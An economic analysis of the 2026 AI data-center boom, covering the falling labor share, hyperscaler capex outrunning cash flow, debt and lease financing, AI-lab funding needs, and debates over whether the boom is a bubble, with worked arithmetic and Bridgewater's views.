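The best evidence for Bridgewater's gap is the fall in workers' share of the country's income. Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up everything people and companies earn from producing GDP, including wages, profits, rents and an allowance for wear on equipment. Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of GDI in the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

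A narrower official measure shows the same trend. It covers businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed people's earnings as labor income. On this measure, labor's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share was 53.7% one quarter earlier and 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Most of the fall came well before the AI boom. Economists have long argued over the causes, which include competition from China, weaker unions, automation and the growing power of large companies.

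AI investment could still explain the latest part of the decline. Suppose GDI is $32 trillion and workers receive half, $16 trillion. If AI adds $260 billion to profits and depreciation combined, and nothing to pay, the workers' share falls to 49.6%. An increase of that size is plausible, since corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and another $206 billion in the third, both at annual rates, and AI chips lose value quickly, which makes depreciation grow fast. Nobody has measured how much of the rise in profits came from AI, so this shows only that the effect could be large enough to explain the recent decline.

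Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income grows 6% in a year while the workers' share drops from 50.5% to 49.6%, their total pay still rises by about 4%. Prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, so in that example workers would be able to buy about as much as before while owners of capital gained, which is close to what Bridgewater described.

### Which households are spending more

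Consumer spending grew too fast in 2026 for most households to be in serious trouble, but high-income households did much of the spending. Their spending has been attributed to the earlier rise in stock prices, while low layoffs helped other households keep up. Bridgewater's July letter calls this a "K-shaped" economy, in which some people do better while others do worse, like the two arms of the letter K.

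Estimates of high earners' share of consumer spending vary widely. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics calculated that the top 10% of earners accounted for about half of it in the second quarter of 2025. In the government's survey of household budgets, their share is closer to a quarter, though rich households are hard to survey and probably underreport their spending. Stock ownership is much less disputed. The richest 10% of households own nearly nine-tenths of the stocks Americans hold, so when AI lifts the market, most of the gain goes to them.

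Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate by Banque de France economists Bigot and Espic that households spend about 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth. They attribute half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025 to this spending. Their estimate covers all stocks, but Furman calculates that seven AI companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the US market since late 2022. If those companies accounted for the same share of the rise in 2025, AI stocks added about 0.4 percentage points to consumption growth and a little under 0.3 points to GDP growth.

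Furman's model produces a similar result. Including the rise in AI stocks as well as the build-out doubles the estimated effect on GDP, from 0.3% to 0.6%, and increases the estimated fall in unemployment from 0.1 to about 0.3 percentage points. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, also thinks the stock market has supported spending more than AI capex has.

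Bridgewater's three co-CIOs attributed the gap between GDP growth and most households' finances partly to AI capital spending, which employs few people per dollar. But most of that money buys imported equipment, so it adds little to GDP. Rising stocks and profits explain more of the gap, because they enrich people who were already well off, whose spending then raises GDP. Households without stocks benefit only indirectly, through jobs serving those who own them. They also face the same higher prices, which are due to tariffs and the war in Iran as well as AI.

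## Who pays for the build-out

A company can pay for data centers from its own business only while its capex stays below its operating cash flow, the cash the business brings in before any investment. If capex keeps growing faster than operating cash flow, it will eventually overtake it, even at a very rich company. Suppose a company has operating cash flow of $100 billion a year, growing by 20% a year, and capex of $50 billion, growing by 70%. After two years, its capex would be $144.5 billion, slightly more than its operating cash flow of $144 billion.

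| $ billion | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 100 | 120 | 144 | 172.8 |
| Capex | 50 | 85 | 144.5 | 245.7 |
| Free cash flow | 50 | 35 | −0.5 | −72.9 |

More generally, if operating cash flow starts at O and grows at rate a, while capex starts at C and grows at rate b, the two are equal after t years:

t = ln(O / C) / ln((1 + b) / (1 + a))

In the example, this takes two years. A company that started with twice the cash flow and the same capex would last four years, only two years longer.

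Amazon's capital spending already exceeds the cash its operations generate. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026. Its purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion, or 82%. As a result, free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

### How much cash the four companies have left

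The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209.1 billion the year before, by Fitzgerald's count. Alphabet had $19.7 billion of free cash flow, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Amazon had minus $42.4 billion, so Microsoft and Meta must have had about $85 billion between them. In the third quarter, only Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive.

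The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months may well turn negative by the end of December. This total fell by $88 billion between June and September because the companies had that much less free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. A year-on-year drop of just over $62 billion in the fourth quarter would bring it below zero. Alphabet alone plans to spend $35–45 billion more in that quarter than it did a year earlier.

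Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion in the third quarter and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. The deficit would have been less than $1 billion without a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion spent on inventory that its finance chief connected with sales of Google's own AI chips. But Alphabet had also run a deficit in the second quarter, the first in its history according to Fortune (2026), and its spending is still rising.

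Alphabet nevertheless reported a profit of $26.2 billion for the quarter. A company that buys $60 billion of servers with a useful life of six years pays the full amount at the start but subtracts only $10 billion a year from its profit as depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the quarter, about a sixth of its capex. Most of the cost of what it is buying now will reduce profits in later years, so rising profits are poor evidence that a company can pay for its data centers out of its own cash.

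### Jensen's warnings in December and February

In December 2025, when the four companies together still had plenty of free cash flow, Jensen gave four reasons why the boom had become more dangerous:

1. Growth that had been mostly digital now needed a huge physical build-out, which was also growing exponentially and met many new constraints.
2. The big technology companies had mostly paid for the early phase themselves, but exponential growth would increasingly require money from outside.
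3. Stock prices had come to assume significant growth. A year earlier, Bridgewater had considered most AI companies cheap relative to likely outcomes. It still had a favorable view of many, but called the situation "more nuanced".
4. The American economy increasingly depended on AI for its growth, which created "a single point of failure".

The delayed data centers of 2026 support Jensen's first reason, and the companies' cash flows strongly support the second. *Bridgewater warns Big Tech's reliance on external capital to fund AI boom* (Nishant, 2025), Reuters' report on the note, is mainly about outside money. In February 2026, analysts at the investment bank Evercore warned that capex could turn some companies' cash flow negative, which they called a "red flag" for stock valuations (Edwards, 2026). Jensen's fourth reason is harder to defend because so much of the spending goes on imports.

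He also named four ways the build-out could fail, though he did not expect any of them:

- The companies might not be able to raise enough money. Jensen thought they could, but did not consider the question settled.
- A breakthrough in how compute is supplied could make many of the new data centers obsolete.
- Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, could stop improving until researchers found a different approach.
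- Over the longer term, a populist backlash could bring much stricter regulation, especially if more households faced rising power prices. He thought AI might become a central issue in the US election of 2028.

Obsolescence is a particular problem for lenders. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. A company that pays for them with a 30-year bond will have replaced them four times before the bond matures.

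By February 2026 the companies were also cutting their share buybacks. Jensen argued that this had much the same effect on investors as a request for new money. If a company cancels a $10 billion buyback, its shareholders have $10 billion less to put into other stocks and bonds. Selling $10 billion of new bonds would take the same amount out of the market.

A company owes nothing on a buyback it cancels, but it can save money this way only until its buybacks reach zero. Alphabet bought back no stock in the third quarter of 2026, so it has no buybacks left to cut. It instead sold $12.4 billion of new shares and $28.7 billion of bonds, raising far more than its $9.1 billion deficit. If its operating cash flow stays the same in the fourth quarter, the money would also just cover the deficit implied by its spending plan for that quarter.

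### Bonds and private loans

A company that sells a bond has to repay it however badly its data centers perform. Its shareholders bear the first losses, and bondholders lose money only if the company can't pay or they have to sell at a lower price. Alphabet's long-term debt rose about 479% in a year, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), but default is still a remote risk for such a profitable company. A fall in bond prices is more likely, because investors may demand higher interest as the companies keep borrowing.

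JPMorgan expected American hyperscalers to sell $150 billion of bonds at home in 2026 and the equivalent of another $100 billion abroad, as Estrada (2026) reports in *What bubble?*. The bank also forecast that investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, would provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years. Seven months earlier, it had put the figure at about $1.5 trillion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025).

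Smaller data center developers can't borrow as easily in the bond market, so many turn to banks or to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, often with money from insurers and pension savers. UBS counted $125 billion of data center and project financing deals in 2025 up to November, up from $15 billion in the same period of 2024.

These loans cover more than 85% of a project's cost on average, according to JPMorgan, and some cover more than 90%. Suppose a developer borrows $850 million to build a $1 billion data center and puts in $150 million of its own. If the data center is then worth only $700 million, the developer loses its whole $150 million and the lenders lose another $150 million. If the lenders had lent only half the cost, they would have lost nothing.

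A lender's main protection is the tenant. A loan to an unknown developer can be quite safe if Microsoft has signed a 15-year lease, since the rent will repay much of the debt. The same loan is much riskier if the tenant is a young AI company that needs new investors every year to pay its bills.

### Leases, joint ventures and guarantees

Outside investors are paying for most of Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas through special purpose vehicles. These are separate companies that own a project and borrow for it, so that the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. TheStreet Pro (2026) put the arrangement's additional interest cost to Meta at $6.5 billion.

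Meta gets flexibility for that money. The leases it announced in October 2025 for the Louisiana site initially run for only four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves, the owners and their lenders have to find another tenant for a giant data center in a rural area. But Meta promised to pay them, up to a limit, if it leaves within the first 16 years and the site has lost value. The outside investors therefore bear only losses that exceed that limit or come after that period.

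Companies across the industry had signed data center leases that had not yet started, with future payments totaling $1.09 trillion, according to an August Reuters count cited on the blog of the software company LightSource. Companies leave such leases off their balance sheets until they start. Alphabet's quarterly filing includes $130.5 billion of them, for data centers and energy, in addition to $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

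Alphabet has also promised $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. If the tenants of those data centers stop paying, Alphabet has to step in. In July, Fortune put the backstops for data centers at about $51 billion. Such guarantees cost little in good times and help smaller companies borrow. But tenants would be most likely to fail if AI demand slumped, when Alphabet's own data centers would also be earning less.

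### Suppliers and investors in the AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic can't pay for their compute from profits, so some of their suppliers have invested in them. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a potential $100 billion investment in OpenAI, tied to new data centers built with Nvidia's chips. AllMind, a financial research site, says OpenAI is burning cash, relies heavily on outside capital, and lacks an investment-grade credit rating.

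An investment like this partly pays for itself. Suppose Nvidia puts $10 billion into a laboratory, which uses all of it to buy Nvidia chips that cost $3 billion to make. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as revenue. If the laboratory then fails, Nvidia's shares in it are worthless, but Nvidia has lost only the $3 billion it spent making the chips. Nvidia's own shareholders could lose much more if they took the $10 billion of sales as a sign of lasting demand and paid a higher price for the stock.

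Cloud companies also partly finance some of their customers. Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog of future revenue includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. The contract makes up only 3% of the backlog.

The AI labs raised record sums in early 2026. In February, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, and OpenAI announced a $110 billion round, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Jensen expected these to be the last private rounds before the two companies went public. He thought they had to release major new products to persuade investors, and that some of the profits they promised would come at the expense of other companies, such as software makers.

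Investors in the AI labs could lose their whole investment, and they have no right to rent or repayment. Until the labs go public, these investors are mostly funds, wealthy people and the technology companies themselves. After that, ordinary savers would own part of the labs through pension and index funds.

So far the early investors have made large gains on paper. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax in the second quarter, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. The gain accounted for most of Amazon's profit that quarter, but it brought in no cash. To use the gain to pay for data centers, Amazon would have to sell some of the stake or borrow against it.

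### A crunch for the laboratories

On July 28, 2026, Jensen warned that the laboratories faced a "looming crunch for capital", according to the summary of his talk in Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026). He also said that regulation, slow adoption and cheaper models could slow their revenue growth. That would make the crunch worse, because a laboratory with disappointing sales needs more money from investors just as they become less willing to provide it.

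A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *桥水：AI明年需要1万亿美元，OpenAI现金年初耗尽*, gives figures for Jensen's argument: the AI industry needed about $643 billion in 2026 and might need $1 trillion in 2027. It adds that OpenAI might have to raise new money in early 2027, in which case the money from its record round will have lasted about a year. The $643 billion is very close to Bridgewater's February estimate of the big four's capex, so it is probably total spending, much of which the companies can still cover themselves.

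JPMorgan was more confident in June. It thought the hyperscalers were still profitable and were choosing to borrow while terms were good, so that they could pay down the debt later. It expected their operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027 and their capex to exceed $1.1 trillion that year. On those figures, they would need about $200 billion from elsewhere. Borrowing that much at 5% interest would cost $10 billion a year, which they could easily afford because it is only about 1% of their operating cash flow.

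They could not keep this up for long if capex grew exponentially. If capex grew by 50% a year after 2027 and operating cash flow by 20%, the gap between them would be $570 billion in 2028 and about $1.2 trillion in 2029. Interest on the debt from all three years would still take less than 8% of operating cash flow. Finding enough lenders would be harder, because all US investment-grade companies together have been selling only about $1.5 trillion of bonds a year. Even if JPMorgan is right about 2027, the debt markets may not be able to support Bridgewater's forecast to the end of the decade.

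Other forecasts also imply heavy borrowing. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. Analysts have sometimes underestimated the deficits. A February projection cited by TheStreet Pro put Amazon's free-cash-flow deficit for 2026 at just over $15 billion, but in the year to September the deficit was already nearly three times as large.

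Amazon will almost certainly need outside money or asset sales to fund its capex plan. If its operating cash flow grows another 29%, it will reach about $217 billion, slightly less than the $220 billion of capex planned for 2026, and Amazon intends to spend meaningfully more in 2027. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in October, "We can fund this plan," and he has good reasons for confidence, since the company's cloud business had its fastest growth in nearly five years.

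Jensen was warning about the laboratories and JPMorgan was describing the hyperscalers, so they disagree less than they seem to. But because the two groups depend on each other, a funding crunch that started with the laboratories, the weakest borrowers, could spread to the hyperscalers, the strongest. If OpenAI couldn't raise money, it would buy less computing from Microsoft and Amazon, whose cash flow would then fall short of forecasts that assume those sales.

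Jensen also did not treat a crunch as certain to stop construction. According to 董, in *桥水基金：AI基建交易大多已被定价，仅持有“很小仓位*, he still thought in September that the market might be slightly underestimating how much companies would build in 2028, provided nothing seriously disrupted them. The risks Jensen named included financing difficulties and construction delays.

### Can interest rates or share prices stop the spending?

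In the December note, Jensen predicted that interest rates and stock prices would affect AI investment less than they affect most investment. He wrote that the people in charge had access to enormous amounts of money and believed they could "control the universe" if they spent enough of it. They would stop only if they lost that belief, not because their share price fell.

Companies' behavior in 2026 mostly fits this prediction. Microsoft's shares fell more than 10% after its January results, but it still raised its spending plans for the year. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7% in July, after it reported its first cash deficit and warned of significantly higher capex in 2027. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, according to *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026), but the company had kept its 2026 plans unchanged and again promised a large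 increase in 2027. Amazon's shares dropped 7% in after-hours trading the same day, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), but Jassy stood by his $220 billion plan.

These falls were a mild test, though, because a lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash and matters little if the company sells few shares. After a 12.64% drop, Alphabet would have to issue about 14% more shares than before to raise another $12.4 billion, but the new shares would still be less than half a percent of the company.

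A laboratory that funds itself by selling shares is much more exposed to a fall in its valuation. If investors value it at $900 billion before they invest, it can raise $100 billion by selling them a tenth of the company. At $300 billion, it would have to sell a quarter. The existing owners might refuse, and new investors might ask why the price had fallen so far.

Higher interest rates would also hurt developers much more than hyperscalers. If rates rise by 2 percentage points, a hyperscaler that borrows $100 billion pays $2 billion more a year, about 1% of Amazon's capex for 2026. If the developer that borrowed $850 million for a $1 billion data center earns $90 million a year after running costs, it has $30.5 million left at 7% interest before repaying any of the loan, a return of about 20% on its own $150 million. At 9% it has $13.5 million left, a return of 9%, which is hardly worth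 the risk. Some developers would cancel their next projects, and the hyperscalers would have to build their own data centers or wait.

Oracle is somewhere in between. Its capex had reached 174% of its operating cash flow, according to LightSource, so for every $100 of cash its operations generated, it had to find another $74 elsewhere. Lenders can slow Oracle's construction, but they can't yet do the same to Microsoft.

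Jensen conceded part of this in February. He wrote that a big enough fall in the stock market could threaten the boom by limiting companies' options for raising money, as happened in 2000, but that the recent fall was about a tenth of that size. His December claim therefore applies best to companies that can fund their own spending, and there are fewer of them each quarter because of the need for outside money that he described in the same note. He may still be right that only a loss of belief can end the boom, but lenders and shareholders would also have to keep believing for it to continue.

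## Is it a bubble, and will the investment pay?

People who call the AI boom a bubble may mean that AI shares cost far more than future earnings can justify, that companies are building more data centers than customers will pay to use, or that the builders will lose money even though the technology works. Strictly speaking, only the first is a bubble, and each can happen without the others.

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Investors had overpaid, but passengers and freight did fill most of the lines. Shareholders earned far less than the promoters had promised, partly because rival companies built competing lines.

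American telecom companies had all three problems in the late 1990s. They laid so much fiber-optic cable that only a few percent of it was carrying traffic in 2002, the year WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 86% in 1999 and had fallen 77% from its peak by October 2002 (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*). The internet succeeded anyway, and online video later used much of the spare cable.

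AI companies can't count on customers who arrive late. Railway track and telecom cable last for decades, but most AI spending goes on servers that companies expect to replace after about six years. If a data center opens in 2026 and customers don't come until 2036, the building and the power connection will still be useful, but the chips will be worth almost nothing.

There was little sign of surplus capacity in 2026, when Microsoft was turning customers away. It is harder to judge whether the shares are overpriced and whether the investment will pay.

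### Did weak households keep policy easy?

The three co-CIOs warned that a bubble could develop if the boom's small benefit to workers led governments to support household incomes and made central banks hesitate to raise interest rates.

Central banks raised rates instead. On September 16, the Federal Reserve raised its rate to a range of 3.75–4%, its first increase in more than three years (Hürriyet Daily News, *Energy shock drives new round of rate rises*). Six days earlier, the European Central Bank had raised its rate to 2.5% (Euronews, *ECB raises rates to 2.5% as energy costs bite*, 2026), its second increase of the year (Koroes, *ECB implements second 25bp hike of year*, 2026). The Bank of Japan then raised its rate to 1.25%, a 31-year high (Euronews, *Japan's central bank raises benchmark interest rate to 1.25%*, 2026).

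The American labor market was also stronger than the co-CIOs had expected. Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chairman, put unemployment at about 4.1% and called the employment side of the Fed's mandate "in good shape", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). With few job losses to worry about, he could concentrate on inflation. When the Fed left rates unchanged in October, two officials dissented because they wanted another increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Officials had signaled that rates might rise again by the end of the year (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*).

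In January, Bridgewater's co-CIOs wrote that central banks were unlikely to need to tighten much "absent a larger inflation shock", and they listed tighter policy among the possibilities for 2026. The war in Iran then brought such a shock. These caveats defend their advice to investors better than their account of how a bubble forms, which requires central banks to hold back even when inflation is a problem.

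Monetary policy was still not very tight. In September, Warsh said he would be "hard-pressed to describe broad financial conditions as restrictive". The real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation, had fallen from about 0.9% at the start of the year to about 0.1% in October. The Fed's rate had risen from about 3.6% to about 3.9%, but annual consumer price inflation had risen from 2.7% to 3.8%. Borrowers who expect inflation to stay that high would find that rate cheap, but those who believe Fed officials' median projection of 2.3% inflation in 2027 would put the real rate at about 1.6%.

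Government budgets fit the co-CIOs' account better, at least in size. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office projected a US deficit of about $1.9 trillion for the fiscal year, or 5.8% of GDP, which is very large for a country with low unemployment. But much of the new stimulus came from a tax law Congress passed in July 2025, six months before the letter, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI's effect on workers. The same law lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income, which supports data center spending much more directly than payments to households would.

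AI shares rose without the help the co-CIOs had expected from central banks. Rising profits and enthusiasm about the technology were evidently enough. By early June, demand for data center chips had pushed American stocks to record highs, 金融界 reported.

### What $730 billion has to earn

The middle of the four hyperscalers' guidance for 2026 is $730 billion. Suppose they spend 65% of it on servers that last six years and 35% on buildings that last twenty. Spreading the cost evenly over those lives gives the yearly depreciation:

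0.65 × 730 / 6 + 0.35 × 730 / 20 = 79 + 13 = $92 billion

If the servers last only three years, they cost $158 billion a year instead of $79 billion, and total depreciation rises to $171 billion.

A company that earns just enough to cover depreciation gets its money back and nothing more. Its investors could have put that money elsewhere, so they also want a return. The equal yearly payment that repays an outlay K over n years with a return of r is:

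payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

To earn a 10% return if the servers last six years, the companies need $139 billion a year from the servers and buildings together, after paying running costs such as electricity, repairs and staff. If those costs take 40% of revenue, which is only an assumption, the companies need $232 billion in revenue a year.

| $ billion a year | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
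|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 92 | 171 |
| Cash needed for a 10% return | 139 | 221 |
| Revenue needed if running costs take 40% | 232 | 368 |

The table covers only what the companies buy in 2026. On the same assumptions, everything they bought from 2024 to 2026 needs revenue of about $440 billion a year if servers last six years and $700 billion if they last three. Another $1 trillion of capex in 2027 would raise the lower figure to about $760 billion. If spending grows exponentially, revenue therefore has to as well, though it can arrive somewhat later.

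These sums overstate the revenue required from AI alone, because the $730 billion includes Amazon's robots and satellites and a good deal of ordinary cloud computing. But they leave out taxes, which would raise the required revenue.

### The dispute over chip lifetimes

Assuming that servers last three years instead of six raises the required revenue by almost 60%. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were assuming far too long a life for their servers. Nvidia releases better chips every year or so, and Burry thought AI servers would be economically out of date after two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating Oracle's 2028 profits by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

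Nvidia answered in a memo to stock analysts that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips stay useful that long. It said its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used and earning good margins. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, also said its A100s were fully booked.

The hyperscalers disagreed about how long servers would last. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years at about the same time.

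Both sides can be right about the chips and still disagree about whether the investment will pay, because an old chip may keep working while the rent it earns falls. Suppose a server costs $60,000 and earns $20,000 after running costs in its first year. If its earnings then fall by 20% a year, it pays for itself during the fifth year. If they fall by 30% a year, it has earned only about $58,800 after six years, so it hasn't covered its cost even if it is still in use.

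The 2026 chip shortage helped the companies' case. Customers who can't get new chips will rent old ones, and Meta had offers for its compute at well above what it had paid. But Burry's argument is about what happens when new chips are plentiful, which nobody has been able to observe yet. If he is right, the companies will have to write off old servers and report lower profits. More importantly, they will have to buy replacements years earlier than planned.

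### Are customers paying enough?

Cloud computing revenue grew very quickly in 2026. Google's cloud revenue was about $31 billion in the third quarter, up from $15.2 billion a year earlier, an increase of about $63 billion at an annual rate. Microsoft's Azure had revenue of more than $75 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025 and has since grown 48%, which is an increase of at least $36 billion a year. Amazon's AWS had revenue of $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and has since grown at its fastest rate in nearly five years, which implies an increase of at least a third, or $44 billion a year.

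Together the three businesses added at least $143 billion of yearly revenue in twelve months. Their parent companies spent about $340 billion on capex in 2025. By the table's arithmetic, that spending requires about $107 billion of revenue if servers last six years, as the companies assume, and $170 billion if they last three, as Burry assumes. The growth in cloud revenue was therefore enough to pay for the 2025 spending on the companies' assumption, but not on Burry's.

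The three companies' 2026 capex sets a higher bar. It comes to about $590 billion, which needs $187 billion of new revenue with six-year servers and almost $300 billion with three-year ones. The lower figure looks attainable if Amazon is right that AWS will grow by more than 40% in 2027. The higher one would require more than twice the increase of the past year. (All of this is rough. Some cloud growth has nothing to do with AI, some capex replaces old servers, and some supports products other than cloud services.)

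The AI laboratories' own revenue is a stricter test than cloud sales, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay for much of their cloud computing with investors' money. A cloud company can therefore report strong sales before anyone outside the industry has paid for the result. OpenAI said that its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic's more than tripled in about four months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion in April. Their combined annualized revenue was therefore at least $50 billion by spring.

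That is still about a ninth of the $440 billion that three years of hyperscaler capex requires. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because they also sell AI through their own products and use it to improve advertising. But their investors need the growth to continue, because the build-out would be a serious loss at the April level of sales.

Customers will keep paying for AI only if they gain more from it than it costs them. The $440 billion is about 1.4% of US GDP. If customers keep half the benefit and sellers get the other half, AI would have to make the US economy about 2.8% more productive than it would otherwise be. The required gain is somewhat smaller because many customers are abroad. An improvement of that size over several years is quite possible, and it would be visible in the statistics.

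The productivity statistics are unclear so far. Warsh called productivity growth "strong" in both September and October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the past two years' range. If AI is already raising productivity a lot, something else must be holding it down. Many companies are still learning to use AI and bear the costs of doing so before they see the gains.

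Surveys of businesses are no more encouraging. McKinsey found in 2026 that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. That figure counts small and large effects alike, so it doesn't show how much those companies gained. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with how fast the AI labs' revenue was growing. A limited number of heavy users, especially companies that write software, may account for much of that revenue.

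### Investors' reaction to the October results

Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever on October 29, and the company lost about $500 billion in market value, Chittum reports. Over the month, Alphabet fell 18.7%, Meta 15.2%, Nvidia 10.4% and Intel 45.3%, according to Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026). Nasdaq-100 companies together lost more than $2 trillion.

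The column presents these falls as a sign that investors had begun to doubt the returns on AI. That is a fair reading for Meta, whose shares fell after it announced faster spending in 2027. Intel's fall had more to do with a poor revenue forecast and problems with PC sales. Alphabet had disappointed investors in its main business, search, where revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and some of them feared that AI was taking users from Google's search engine. Amazon's advertising sales and its profit forecast for the holidays were also lower than expected.

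Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading. Its cloud business was growing quickly, and it had spent less in the quarter than analysts predicted. Investors seem to have been distinguishing between companies by what each was getting for its spending. In the Federal Reserve's October transcript, Warsh similarly said that market participants in general were becoming "somewhat more discerning in their capital allocations".

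John Bilton of JPMorgan Asset Management was optimistic. He accepted that investors might have overestimated growth, but did not expect it to turn negative overall. He may well be right about demand for computing, but investors who paid prices based on higher growth could still lose money.

### Jensen, Dalio and the optimists

Greg Jensen has said since 2024 that the AI bubble is still to come. According to a summary on Bridgewater's profile page, he reasons that the greatest bubbles need both a transformational technology and favorable economic and monetary conditions. In November 2025 he said the speculative phase had not yet begun, according to cls.cn's *Bridgewater Exec Refutes Bubble Theory* (2025). He thought people who saw a bubble did not understand how much AI could do.

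This is not easy to reconcile with what Jensen and the other two co-CIOs told clients that autumn. Hedgeweek quotes them as saying that stock valuations were "as optimistic as they’ve been in nearly a century". They also said it was unclear whether AI spending would bring in enough cash to justify share prices. Jensen could answer that high prices are reasonable if AI is about to raise profits by an unusual amount. In December he saw a "reasonable probability that we will soon find ourselves in a bubble", and thought prices could become "a lot more stretched" first, especially if the Fed put the weak labor market ahead of inflation. The Fed has since put inflation first, so one of his two conditions was weaker at the end of 2026 than when he wrote.

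Ray Dalio thinks AI is already in a bubble. In January 2026 he said it was in the early stages (Bove, 2026, *Ray Dalio says AI is in 'the early stages of a bubble'*), and by the summer he was comparing it with 1929 and 2000. In Singapore on October 7, he said that much of the money going into AI was borrowed and that rising interest rates were bringing the bubble closer to bursting, 金融界 reports.

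Dalio also expects AI to be one of the most important sources of productivity in history. He thinks people rightly see that a technology will change the world, then invest too much in it and borrow to do so. Both claims can be true, as they were for the telecom companies of the 1990s.

Ray Dalio's account of how a bubble bursts depends on the difference between wealth and money (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*). Suppose a company has a million shares and someone buys one for $100. The owners' shares are now worth $100 million on paper, although only $100 has changed hands. If the owners all tried to sell at that price, there might not be buyers with $100 million to spend. Prices hold as long as few owners need cash. Higher interest payments can force many to sell at once, and Dalio adds that a wealth tax could do the same.

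The falls in share prices after the September rate increase are consistent with Dalio's warnings of a bubble, but disappointment over Alphabet's search business could also explain them. The warnings are also hard to test because he gives no date. An investor who sold in January after reading that a bubble was in its early stages would have missed the rise to record highs in June.

The optimists include Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told investors in June to expect extraordinary returns and said that people who still questioned the payoff from data centers sounded mad. His company sells the chips and gets paid whether or not its customers make a profit. Pringle quotes a better argument from Conrad DeQuadros, the head of economics at Citi Wealth. He points out that profit margins were being squeezed in earlier investment bubbles, while American companies' margins are now close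 to record highs and their finances are strong. This makes a wave of bankruptcies like that of 2002 less likely among the largest companies. Current margins are weaker evidence about returns, because most of the cost of the servers bought in 2026 has yet to reduce reported profits.

### Why spending can grow while shares disappoint

In an interview with the technology publication The Information that Bridgewater dates to September 17, 2026, Jensen said the firm held only a very small position in AI infrastructure. According to 华尔街见闻's account, he said infrastructure had been an excellent trade two years earlier, but prices now reflected most of the expected growth. Bridgewater had modeled the data center build-out and its effect on each part of the supply chain through 2028, and found little left to gain. He was more interested in companies that would benefit from using AI or be hurt by it.

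He can hold this view and still expect spending to grow quickly, because a share price already includes the growth that investors expect. Suppose a chip supplier has sales of $100 million, and investors expect them to rise by 80% next year. They value the company at five times next year's sales, or $900 million. If sales rise by only 50%, to $150 million, the same multiple gives a value of $750 million, so the shares fall by a sixth even though sales grew by half. If investors also become less confident and pay only four times sales, the shares fall by a third.

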